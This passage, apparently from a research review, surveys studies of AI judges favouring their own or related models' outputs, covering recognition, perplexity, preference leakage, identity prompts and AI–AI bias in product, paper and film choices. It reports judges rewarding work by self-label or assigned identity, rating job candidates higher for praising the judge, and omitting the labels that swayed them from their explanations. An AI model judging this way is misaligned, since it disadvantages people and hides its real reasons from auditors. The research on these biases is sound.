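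When asked to identify their own answers, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given around 50%, so GPT-3.5 must have been choosing on another basis. Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers as their own, and that the pattern hardly changed when the models were asked which answer they preferred. They conclude that the models were looking for the best answer, regardless of who had written it. If so, a model claims a text because it rates the text highly, which reverses the causal order Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

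In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, one text at a time, with no other answer to compare it with, and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for short texts and 98% for longer ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author in its written reasoning because it "isn't released yet".

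Such results show that models are bad at naming an author, which is harder than choosing between two texts. St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to this kind of difference in method. They tested up to 21 models and found that recognition was generally better with two texts side by side, and better when the other author was a weaker model. The gap in strength, measured by a public leaderboard based on human votes, accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in each judge's accuracy. Even against an author of equal strength, 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above 50% in side-by-side tests. Some ordinary models therefore do seem to recognise their own text, but weakly and only in some formats.

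Pombal and colleagues tested for a direct link between recognition and bias by asking nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. They then calculated the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, separately for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and those they did not. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for code that it failed to claim. This fits the recognition account, but it also fits what Davidson and colleagues found, since a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a working one may both pass it and claim it as its own. On IFEval, the gap was much smaller, with ratios of 1.16 for recognised outputs and 1.09 for unrecognised ones.

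### Familiarity and perplexity

The familiarity account needs a measure of how predictable a text is to a given model, and the usual one is perplexity. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a judge gave the words of a three-word phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A phrase whose words had probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 would have a perplexity of 16. Because a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

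In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges favour low perplexity itself. They tested eight judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, and GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

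To find out why judges favoured their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Of the six judges they could examine this way, four chose the lower-perplexity, or more predictable, answer more often than human voters did. When perplexity was similar, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers conclude that models prefer familiar text, and favour their own because it is the most familiar to them.

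The evidence has a large gap, however, because the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and so never tested the explanation on the judge with the strongest bias. Several Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did, but the researchers had no human votes on those models' own answers, so they couldn't relate this to self-preference. One of the four judges that fit the pattern, oasst-pythia-12b, is also a problem for the theory because it tended to undervalue its own answers, even though it favoured predictable text and its own text was more predictable to it than other models' text.

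Later tests suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for at most about 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, a judge favoured an English answer more if the other answer was in Chinese than if both were in English. For the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, Pombal and colleagues still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on programming tests, though the ratio was close to 1 on medical advice and IFEval.

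Chae and colleagues raise another objection to the familiarity explanation. In their story task, each judge should have found its own selections of ingredients the most familiar, yet self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for quality and strictness. Familiarity also cannot explain why a judge's score changes when only the authorship label changes.

### Shared training and preference leakage

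Developers often train a new model (the student) on text written by an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher or a closely related model later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students' answers against each other. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is a fifth higher. The same holds for Gemini and its own student, so the preference leakage score is 20%. A difference in quality between the students can't produce this result by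 itself, because the judges disagree about the same answers.

Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
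| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no obvious threshold below which it vanished. When the student was given four of the teacher's answers as examples but not trained on them, the score was slightly negative. Both results suggest that the cause is what the student learns during training.

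The judges could not reliably identify their students' text. Their accuracy ranged from 30 to 53%, no better than guessing, although a small program trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time. The answers therefore had distinguishing features, and the judges apparently favoured those features without recognising whose they were. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, and the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The rewriting itself may have caused part of that drop, since passing both answers through one model makes them more alike.

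All the large scores in the main experiment came from pairs that included Gemini. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1% and 1.7%, so using the same model as teacher and judge evidently does not always produce a bias. These two judges may have had similar preferences to begin with, perhaps because their own training data overlapped, but their developers don't publish enough about the data to check.

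### Same-family preference without self-judging

If shared training contributes to the bias, a judge should also favour answers from other models in its family when its own answers aren't being compared. In *Who Judges Matters*, four judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers by models from the same four families, but no judge saw its own answers. The study covered 194 prompts and 9,312 judgments, with every pair of answers shown in both orders.

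The researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lift was positive in all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looks biased by 16 points, but about half of that reflects the strength of its answers. Yi looks neutral because its answers were weak.

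The effect remained after the researchers controlled for quality. In a regression, the coefficient for same-family judging was 0.270 without controls and 0.301 with controls for answer quality, length, style and other factors. Human ratings provided a more independent check. On 248 comparisons where two raters agreed, the coefficient was 0.370 before the researchers added the human verdict and 0.382 afterwards. The raters agreed only moderately overall (Cohen's kappa 0.482), so they may have missed real differences. But general quality is unlikely to be the cause, since all the judges saw the same answers. Quality could explain the effect only if each judge were unusually good at seeing the merits of its own family's answers.

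*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, compares each judge with human raters and six control judges, and also finds extra favour for related models in most cases. This extra favour averaged 5.2 points for answers by Llama-3-70B. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) find that some related models also favour one another's image captions, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible.

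*Who Judges Matters* also connects shared training with familiarity. Answers from a judge's own family had an average perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When the researchers added predictability to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They warn that this does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. Training could make a style both easier to predict and more highly rated, and the measurement used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

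### A stranger's essay

Suppose a judge that favours its own writing compares two equally good, unlabelled essays. One, by a stranger, is word for word what the judge would have written, and the other is in a different style. All three explanations predict that the judge will prefer the stranger's essay, because it has only the text to go on. Telling the explanations apart requires changing the case.

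The recognition account holds that the judge favours the essay because it mistakes the essay for its own. A researcher could test this by asking the judge who wrote the essay. If the judge consistently named someone else and still favoured the essay just as much, recognition could not explain that judge's preference. Li and colleagues came close to this finding with judges that favoured student models they could not identify. A judge may still detect its own style without being able to report it, but that kind of recognition is hard to distinguish from familiarity.

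On the familiarity account, a judge favours an essay because it finds the text predictable, whoever it thinks wrote it. Replacing some of the words with equally good but less expected ones should therefore shrink the preference. The account would fail if the preference stayed the same, or if the judge favoured its own essays over equally predictable ones by others. Pombal and colleagues' result for programming is evidence of the latter, although outputs in the same quarter can still differ in predictability.

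If shared training explains the preference, other judges trained on similar data should also favour the stranger's essay, and the preference should weaken as the overlap in training shrinks. If judges with no common training favoured it just as strongly, the cause would have to be something broader, such as a shared preference for model-written text. Żatuchin found such a preference in models choosing between offers, with no detectable additional preference for their own model's text. Evidence that models with nearly the same training did not favour one another would also count against the shared-training explanation.

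More than one of these explanations can be true, because training determines which text is predictable to a model, and predictable features could serve as cues for recognition. But in their simple form, none of them explains why some judges in Yang and colleagues' study rated their own answers too low. Familiarity explains these judges least well, since a judge's own text should be predictable to it whether or not it overrates that text. Some other influence must outweigh familiarity in those judges, such as training that teaches a model to mark answers by standards it doesn't follow when it writes.

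In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would edit an essay to change how predictable it is to the judge, use human raters to confirm that its quality had not changed, and ask the judge each time whether it had written the essay. *Who Judges Matters* recommends a similar test, without the authorship question, as the direct way to find out whether familiarity is a cause of the preference.

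## What happens when a model is told whose work it is judging

Researchers can leave the text as it is and tell the judge something, true or false, about the work or about itself. Some studies attach an authorship label to the work. Others give the judge an assigned identity by telling it which model it is. Both methods change verdicts, but not always in favour of the judge's own work or of AI in general.

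### Labels on work that contains no prose

In the story task of Chae and colleagues, ten models chose from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, which produced 300 sets. The models' choices differed enough that a simple program, which compared each set with the most similar others, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. But because the sentences were ready-made, no set contained the prose of the model that chose it.

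The models first scored the sets blind, on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. After controlling for quality and strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 points without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two discriminated little between sets, and on every criterion at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. A judge that scores nearly everything alike will give its own weak sets higher scores than the rest of the panel does, and this difference appears as self-preference in the regression.

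Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average was still 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The blind test therefore gives no good evidence of a general self-preference, though it can't rule out a moderate one. The judges also differed a good deal in their self-preference.

For the second experiment, the researchers paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally when blind. One set in each pair was the judge's own and the other came from another model. Their overall scores differed by no more than 0.25 points, and their scores on each criterion by no more than one. The judge then scored each set again, once with a note calling it "your own selection" and once with a note attributing it to "another language model". Each note was therefore true half of the time. In outline, the analysis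 fitted

score = base + *L* (if the note says "your own") + *A* (if the judge really made the set) + *I* (if both hold).

The base score, for another model's set with a true label, was about 4.48. The estimates were *L* = 0.43, *A* = 0.02 and *I* = −0.01, and only *L* was statistically significant. So a judge gave about 4.9 to a set labelled as its own and 4.5 to one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. *A* is near zero partly because the researchers had matched the sets for quality. The near-zero value of *I* is more informative, because it means a false label raised the score about as much as a true one.

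All ten judges scored sets higher when the sets were labeled as the judge's own, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap, even though it had scored its own sets 0.90 points below those of other models in the blind test. A judge's response to the label is evidently separate from how it scores its own work blind.

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points relative to blind scoring and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap was a penalty on work attributed to someone else. Six judges scored sets higher when they were labelled "own" and lower when they were labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under the "own" label but did not reliably lower them under the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under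 both labels.

The effect also appeared in ordinary writing, though less uniformly. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used a separate model to even out the style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It made no significant difference to expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label may make the judge see the same proposal as bolder and therefore harder to carry out, since simple favoritism would not explain the lower feasibility score.

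The wording of the story prompt allows another explanation. The prompt stated that the judge had earlier picked these 20 ingredients as the most useful for a story. A high score fits that choice, and a model trained on human conversation may keep to a position it has supposedly taken. This would still distort the score, but the bias would be more towards staying consistent than towards favouring its own work.

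Such labels occur in practice whenever a system asks a model to review its own earlier draft. They don't always lead the model to favour its own work, as Guey and Bougault's revision test showed for models that could see their own drafts.

### Telling a model who it is

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed the judge's identity instead of labelling the work. They ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task adapted from psychology. The model receives eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "success", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "failure". After each word it must write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini. An answer scores 100% if the model gives its own name to every pleasant word and the rival's name to every unpleasant one. A score of 50% means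 no preference.

The researchers first used the public websites of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Average scores ranged from 86.7% to 98.4%, so all three models strongly favoured their own names. Claude sometimes wrote its own name after every word, and the stated reason was to avoid attaching negative words to a competitor. The researchers excluded those answers, but including them changed the averages only modestly.

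They then repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model directly. The preference disappeared, with average scores of 51.3% against Claude and 52.7% against Gemini. The likely reason was the system prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's first message. On the website, the system prompt begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT, but a request through the API need not include one. Without it, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

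GPT-4o's individual answers were mostly lopsided, even though their average was near 50%. In the comparison with Gemini, 125 answers favoured GPT, 114 favoured Gemini and one was even. The scores were spread almost as widely as the scale permits, so most answers must have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name and nearly all the unpleasant words to the other. The task seems to push a model into taking a side, but GPT-4o did not consistently favour GPT.

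Lehr and colleagues then added one sentence to the system prompt telling GPT-4o which model it was. Its preference for GPT returned when it was told it was ChatGPT, and shifted to Gemini or Claude when it was told it was one of those. They later repeated the test with four other model families and with Kingo, a model they invented. The table gives the average score in favour of the model's *true* name.

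| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, against the invented Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against the invented Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, against Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
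| Qwen3 VL 235B, against Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, against Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3, against DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% |

The false identity reduced the preference for the true name in all ten rows and reversed it in eight. The effect extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google was 97.9% when it was given the identity of ChatGPT and 10.0% when it was given that of Gemini. Preferences between chief executives changed less, apparently because the models already favored some executives over others. Even with the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

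These reversals may be harder to produce in newer models, because a false identity would have to override the correct one. Lehr and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because neither had a firm identity. When they questioned four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the models correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials without a system prompt.

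### From word lists to decisions

A preference in a word game need not affect a judgment that matters. Lehr and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash three kinds of request for advice, each supposedly from an organisation with a real decision to make:

- A marketing firm wanted to know how strong a job candidate was. The file gave an ordinary degree and two years' experience, and added that the candidate admired one AI model and thought another overrated.
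- A software firm asked about security software whose maker had built it on one model and dismissed the competitor.
- A hospital asked how safe a medical chatbot was. One model powered it, and another powered a rival product.

The researchers varied which model the text praised and which model's identity they assigned to the judge, and collected 240 responses for each combination. In 20 of 24 tests, the judge gave a significantly higher rating to the candidate or product aligned with its assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests. Gemini did so in eight, showed no significant difference in three, and favoured the rival's chatbot in one. The effect was more consistent when the assigned identity was false, appearing in all 12 of those tests compared with eight of the 12 with a true identity.

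Most of the differences were small. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. As Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The largest gap was 0.55 points, for the medical chatbot, but many were less than a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues point out that a model's ratings vary so little from one response to the next that a small gap can still be reliable. They also calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the self-aligned option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the alternative 65.6% of the time over all the tests, with 70.6% for GPT-4o and 60.6% for Gemini.

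The 65.6% describes how often the candidate who admires the judge would rank higher if an organisation ranked otherwise identical applications by these ratings. No judge compared two candidates directly, because each response rated a single option. A candidate with a clearly better record would still win, since even a quarter of a point is little on a seven-point scale, but a remark about chatbots could decide the order of near-equal candidates.

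Because each text praised one model and belittled the other, the tests also leave unclear whether the judge rewarded the compliment or punished the insult. A version with praise alone would separate the two. Either way, the judge is responding to something that has little to do with whether a person can do a marketing job.

### Is the model playing a part?

A sceptic can accept all these results and deny that they reveal a preference. On this view, "You are ChatGPT" tells the model to play a role. The model has read plenty of text in which speakers defend themselves and their employers, so it produces what a loyal ChatGPT would say. Given a different role, it would show a different loyalty. Lehr and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that the models have a basic association between "self" and "good", and that giving a model an identity directs this association at a particular name.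 They offer several further experiments in support.

The first test checked whether merely mentioning a name makes a model favour it. Lehr and colleagues told the models who they were *not*, as in "You are not ChatGPT", so that the name appeared without the identity. If the mention alone were responsible, this prompt should have raised GPT's score. The results depended on the wording. With one version, GPT-4o's score for GPT over Gemini was 41.8% after "not ChatGPT" and 77.1% after "not Gemini", the pattern expected if identity drives the preference. With another, the figures were 50.4% and 37.8%, the opposite pattern. Across six comparisons, three significantly supported the identity explanation, one showed no significant difference and two went the other way. The researchers accept that a name may have some effect by itself, but none of the negations produced a shift nearly as large as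 a plain statement of identity had in GPT-4o.

Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred its own name in all six of its negated conditions, even when the prompt denied that it was Gemini. Its scores ranged from 71.1% to 87.0%. It may associate Gemini with good things whatever identity the prompt gives it. That would also explain why its preference for Gemini over GPT did not reverse in the main test.

When GPT-4o was given the identity of an invented model, Kingo, it assigned nearly all the pleasant words to Kingo and its equally fictitious maker, Ramp AI. With a well-known product, the model might be drawing on favourable things it has read, but its training data could not have led it to favour Kingo or Ramp AI. Role-playing can explain the result, because an actor can defend an invented character as easily as a real one.

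The pronoun tests address role-playing more directly. Lehr and colleagues removed the system prompt, so the models were given no role to play, and replaced the model names with "I, me, myself" on one side and "they, not me, other" on the other. GPT-4o gave the favourable answer 99.9% of the time and Gemini 78.0%. A second version with "us, we, ourselves" gave similar results. This is good evidence that the association exists before anyone assigns the model an identity.

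But it is less clear whom the pronouns refer to. They are in the user's message, where "me" ordinarily means the user, so a polite model might pair "me" with the pleasant words as a courtesy to the user. People also tend to write favourably about themselves, so a model trained on their text will link "me" with "good" whoever "me" refers to. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from such associations, in which case the model's behaviour would show a real preference, but not one about the model itself.

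Their remaining argument is that a role-player should play a neutral part when asked to, but an instruction to be neutral changed little. A more telling experiment would keep the identity and change the character, for example by telling a model that it is Kingo, a modest system whose makers consider it worse than GPT. The model should still give Kingo the pleasant words if it has a fixed link between "self" and "good", but should give them to GPT if it is acting out a description.

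The job candidate gets the lower rating under either account. The difference matters more to whoever writes the system prompt, since a preference that belongs to a role could disappear if the role were written better. It also bears on whether a self that one sentence can reassign has any interests to serve, which the word-pairing results can't settle.

### Labels that favour people over AI

Telling a model that a text was written by an AI rather than a human usually lowers the score it gives, the opposite of what we would expect if models favored AI as a group. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and to pairs of short stories. They swapped only the labels, not the order of the texts, so position bias could not explain the difference. With stories, GPT-4o chose the first one 78%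 of the time when it was labeled human and the second AI-generated, and 62% of the time when the labels were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from 83% to 61%. With factual answers, the shifts were only 4 and 6 percentage points.

The label "a human expert in the field" had more effect than the label "human". On the factual questions, swapping "expert" and "unknown source" moved GPT-4o by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human" and "unknown source". Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels as expert, human, AI, unknown. They infer that "expert" ranks above "human", since they never compared the two directly, but the AI label did consistently beat the unknown source. The models seem to defer to credentials.

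*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found a bias in the same direction, but its size varied widely. On stories, the advantage of the label "human" over "AI" ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Other irrelevant labels could have larger effects. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated moved Qwen3 235B's judgments of stories by 74 points, while gender labels had almost no effect on any judge.

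The judges hardly ever mentioned the source label when they explained their choices. The rate was zero in the first study and at most 2% in the second. They wrote about clarity or completeness instead. Qwen cited the author's education in 76% of its explanations on the factual questions, so the format did not prevent judges from mentioning a label. An auditor who read only the stated reasons would miss the effect of a label naming a human or an AI.

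Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared models with people. Their material came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They took 30 of Queneau's versions and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two better fitted the intended style:

| Labels shown | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
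|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

In Haverals and Martin's test of literary style, swapping the authorship labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 points and models' by 34.3. Queneau's fame did not cause the models' larger shift, since they showed much the same bias with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with a label that credited an "award-winning AI". When 14 models judged texts by all 14, the bias was still 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training. Such a prejudice is probably strongest for literary style, which is consistent with the much smaller shifts on factual questions.

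These results suggest another explanation for part of the finding of Chae and colleagues. Both labels in their experiment referred to AI systems, but only one contained the words "language model". Some of the penalty on work by "another language model" could therefore be the ordinary penalty on work labelled as AI, which the phrase "your own selection" avoids. Using a label such as "selected by you, a language model" would test this. None of these studies compared "your own work" with "a human's work", so models may favour themselves over other models and still rank both below people.

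### Labels that carry a brand

Naming a particular model also brings in its reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write short blog posts on ten titles. The three models then voted for the best post on each title with no author labels, with true labels and with two different sets of false labels.

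Labeling a post "Claude" helped it with every judge, and labeling it "Gemini" hurt it with every judge, including Gemini. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes without labels and 11.3% with true labels. It gave ChatGPT's posts 60.7% when they carried Claude's name. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's name. Scores for particular qualities moved in the same direction but by at most 12 points, so choosing a single winner magnified the effect.

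The results with false labels suggest that both judges favor the Claude name over the Gemini name. With true labels alone, this shared preference would have looked like self-preference in Claude and a bias against its own work in Gemini. Chae and colleagues avoided model names for this reason. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 30 blog posts, and the percentages depend on repeated votes on the same ten titles.

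Even so, a model that pairs its own name with words like "wonderful" evidently will not always favour work attributed to that name. Saraf and colleagues tested the same three models that Lehr and colleagues had questioned on their websites. In the earlier word-pairing task, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own name the favourable answer about 90% of the time, but when it judged blog posts, it was biased against those attributed to Gemini. Confusion about its identity is unlikely to be the reason, because the model named its own family correctly every time Lehr and colleagues asked, even without a system prompt.

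## Whether models favour offers described by AI over offers described by people

Models often rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written. Most offers carry no such label, and Laurito and colleagues tested how models choose from the prose alone. Models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. The difference was large for consumer products and smaller for scientific papers and films.

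Laurito and colleagues copied their design from studies of hiring discrimination. In the Swedish study that inspired it, researchers sent employers identical job applications under either Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues likewise kept the item the same and changed who described it, but they never told the chooser who had written each description.

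### Products, papers and films

Five models acted as both writers and choosers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each item already had a description by a person, and the models wrote theirs from different material for each kind of item:

- For 109 products from an online shop, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features without any sales language. Each model then wrote a new description from the list.
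- For 100 scientific papers, the model read the full text without the abstract and wrote a new abstract. The researchers asked for a similar length, because the models otherwise wrote two or three times as much as the human authors.
- For 250 films, the model received only the title and year and wrote a plot summary from memory. The human summaries came from Wikipedia.

In their 2024 preprint, Laurito and colleagues asked models to pick an item, not to judge the writing. For products, they told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it must choose even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". For papers and films, they asked which paper to include in a literature review and which film to recommend for purchase. The models could properly have rewarded good prose if they had been asked for the better text, but they were asked what to buy or cite.

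Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, were given the same choices as the models without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description. The AI–AI bias is the difference between these two rates.

| Item | Writer | People | Models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
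| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Exaggerated advertising does not seem to explain why models preferred products described by AI. In the preprint, one prompt told the writing model to make the description attractive to buyers, and another asked only for a product listing. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, seven of the eight models making the choices picked the AI-described product at rates that differed by three percentage points or less between the two prompts. The smallest of the eight, Qwen1.5-4B, had hardly any preference under either prompt.

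The film figures are less dependable. Żatuchin later rebuilt the results from the public data and found that GPT-3.5 had failed to make a valid choice in more than a fifth of its film trials. In three separate runs judging GPT-4's summaries, GPT-3.5 chose the AI-described film 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. The published figure comes from the 70% run.

### Whether people are the right standard

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for offers described by AI as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the preference people show, since people should also notice any real sign of quality in the prose.

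Only six people judged each kind of item, but the gap between people and models on products is too large for one or two unusual tastes to explain. If all six judged equally many pairs and two of them never chose a product with GPT-4's description, the other four would still have chosen it only 54% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the models. But for films, one person could move the human figure by up to 17 points, which is more than the whole gap.

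The scoring also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The preprint counts people's "no preference" answers in the human total but leaves invalid model answers out of the model total. With GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the AI-described item 94 times in 322, or 29%, and had no preference 42 times. Dividing the undecided answers equally would raise the human rate to 36%, still 30 points below the models. For papers with GPT-3.5's abstracts, the same correction adds about seven points to the human rate, which would remove most of the 11-point gap if the published figures use the same scoring.

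Models might pick up real signs of quality that people miss, so a larger sample would not settle whether human taste is the right standard. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, though they think a bias is more likely. They are more cautious about papers, because an abstract shows how its authors write and so gives some legitimate evidence about the paper, and they call that result inconclusive.

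Choices can also be compared with an even split, since both descriptions referred to the same item. By that standard, models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions by 39 points, while people disfavoured them by up to 14. People, like models, favoured GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, an effect that Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma". An even split is the better standard for testing whether a chooser responds to prose at all. The human rate is more useful for the practical question of who gains and who loses when a model takes over a choice that a person used to make.

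Laurito and colleagues suggest that social biases may explain part of any gap that survives these objections. Human prose sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and AI prose usually lacks them. A model biased against some groups of people would therefore choose AI-written text more often, even if it didn't favour AI authorship. The researchers expect that social bias and a reaction to AI authorship both contribute, but their data can't separate the two. A follow-up could compare the gap for human writers from different backgrounds. If it were just as large for writers whose prose contains no such signs, social bias would not be the main cause.

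### A letter and a reply

PNAS, which published the study, also printed a critical letter and a response. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that nothing in the experiments identifies the author of each description, so the models may favour certain habits of style rather than AI as a group. Yu adds that amateur human writing may be less polished, and that models trained to communicate effectively may be rewarding effective communication rather than showing prejudice.

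In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that most of the human texts were not amateur work, because online sellers often hire professional writers and researchers take great care over their abstracts. They also point out that they had defined the bias as the excess over human preference, so prose that is effective with people can't produce it. Prose that is effective only with models would, but they consider that the problem they set out to study.

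Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be reacting to an "AI style" that makes whatever it describes seem better, a halo effect, rather than to the writer's identity. They maintain that this is still a reasoning error, because the style of a description is poor evidence about a product, and that it harms human writers just as much. Yu's objection is therefore a reason not to call the result in-group partiality, but it doesn't address the harm to human sellers. Both sides want tests with a larger and more varied group of people.

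### A shared taste or a taste for one's own

A model that often chooses its own descriptions may favour its own prose in particular, or prose that all models favour. Laurito and colleagues subtitled their preprint *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*, but dropped "their own" from the published title. Żatuchin's re-analysis suggests that this change was correct.

The re-analysis starts from a table with one column for each writer and one row for each chooser. Each cell gives the share of trials in which that chooser preferred the item described by that writer to the same item described by a person. Żatuchin divides each cell into parts:

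cell = overall average + writer's appeal + chooser's leaning + own-model premium + noise.

A writer's appeal is how much better than average its text does across all choosers. A chooser's leaning is how much more often than average it picks AI-described items, whichever model wrote the descriptions. The own-model premium applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model.

A small example uses the preprint's product results for two models:

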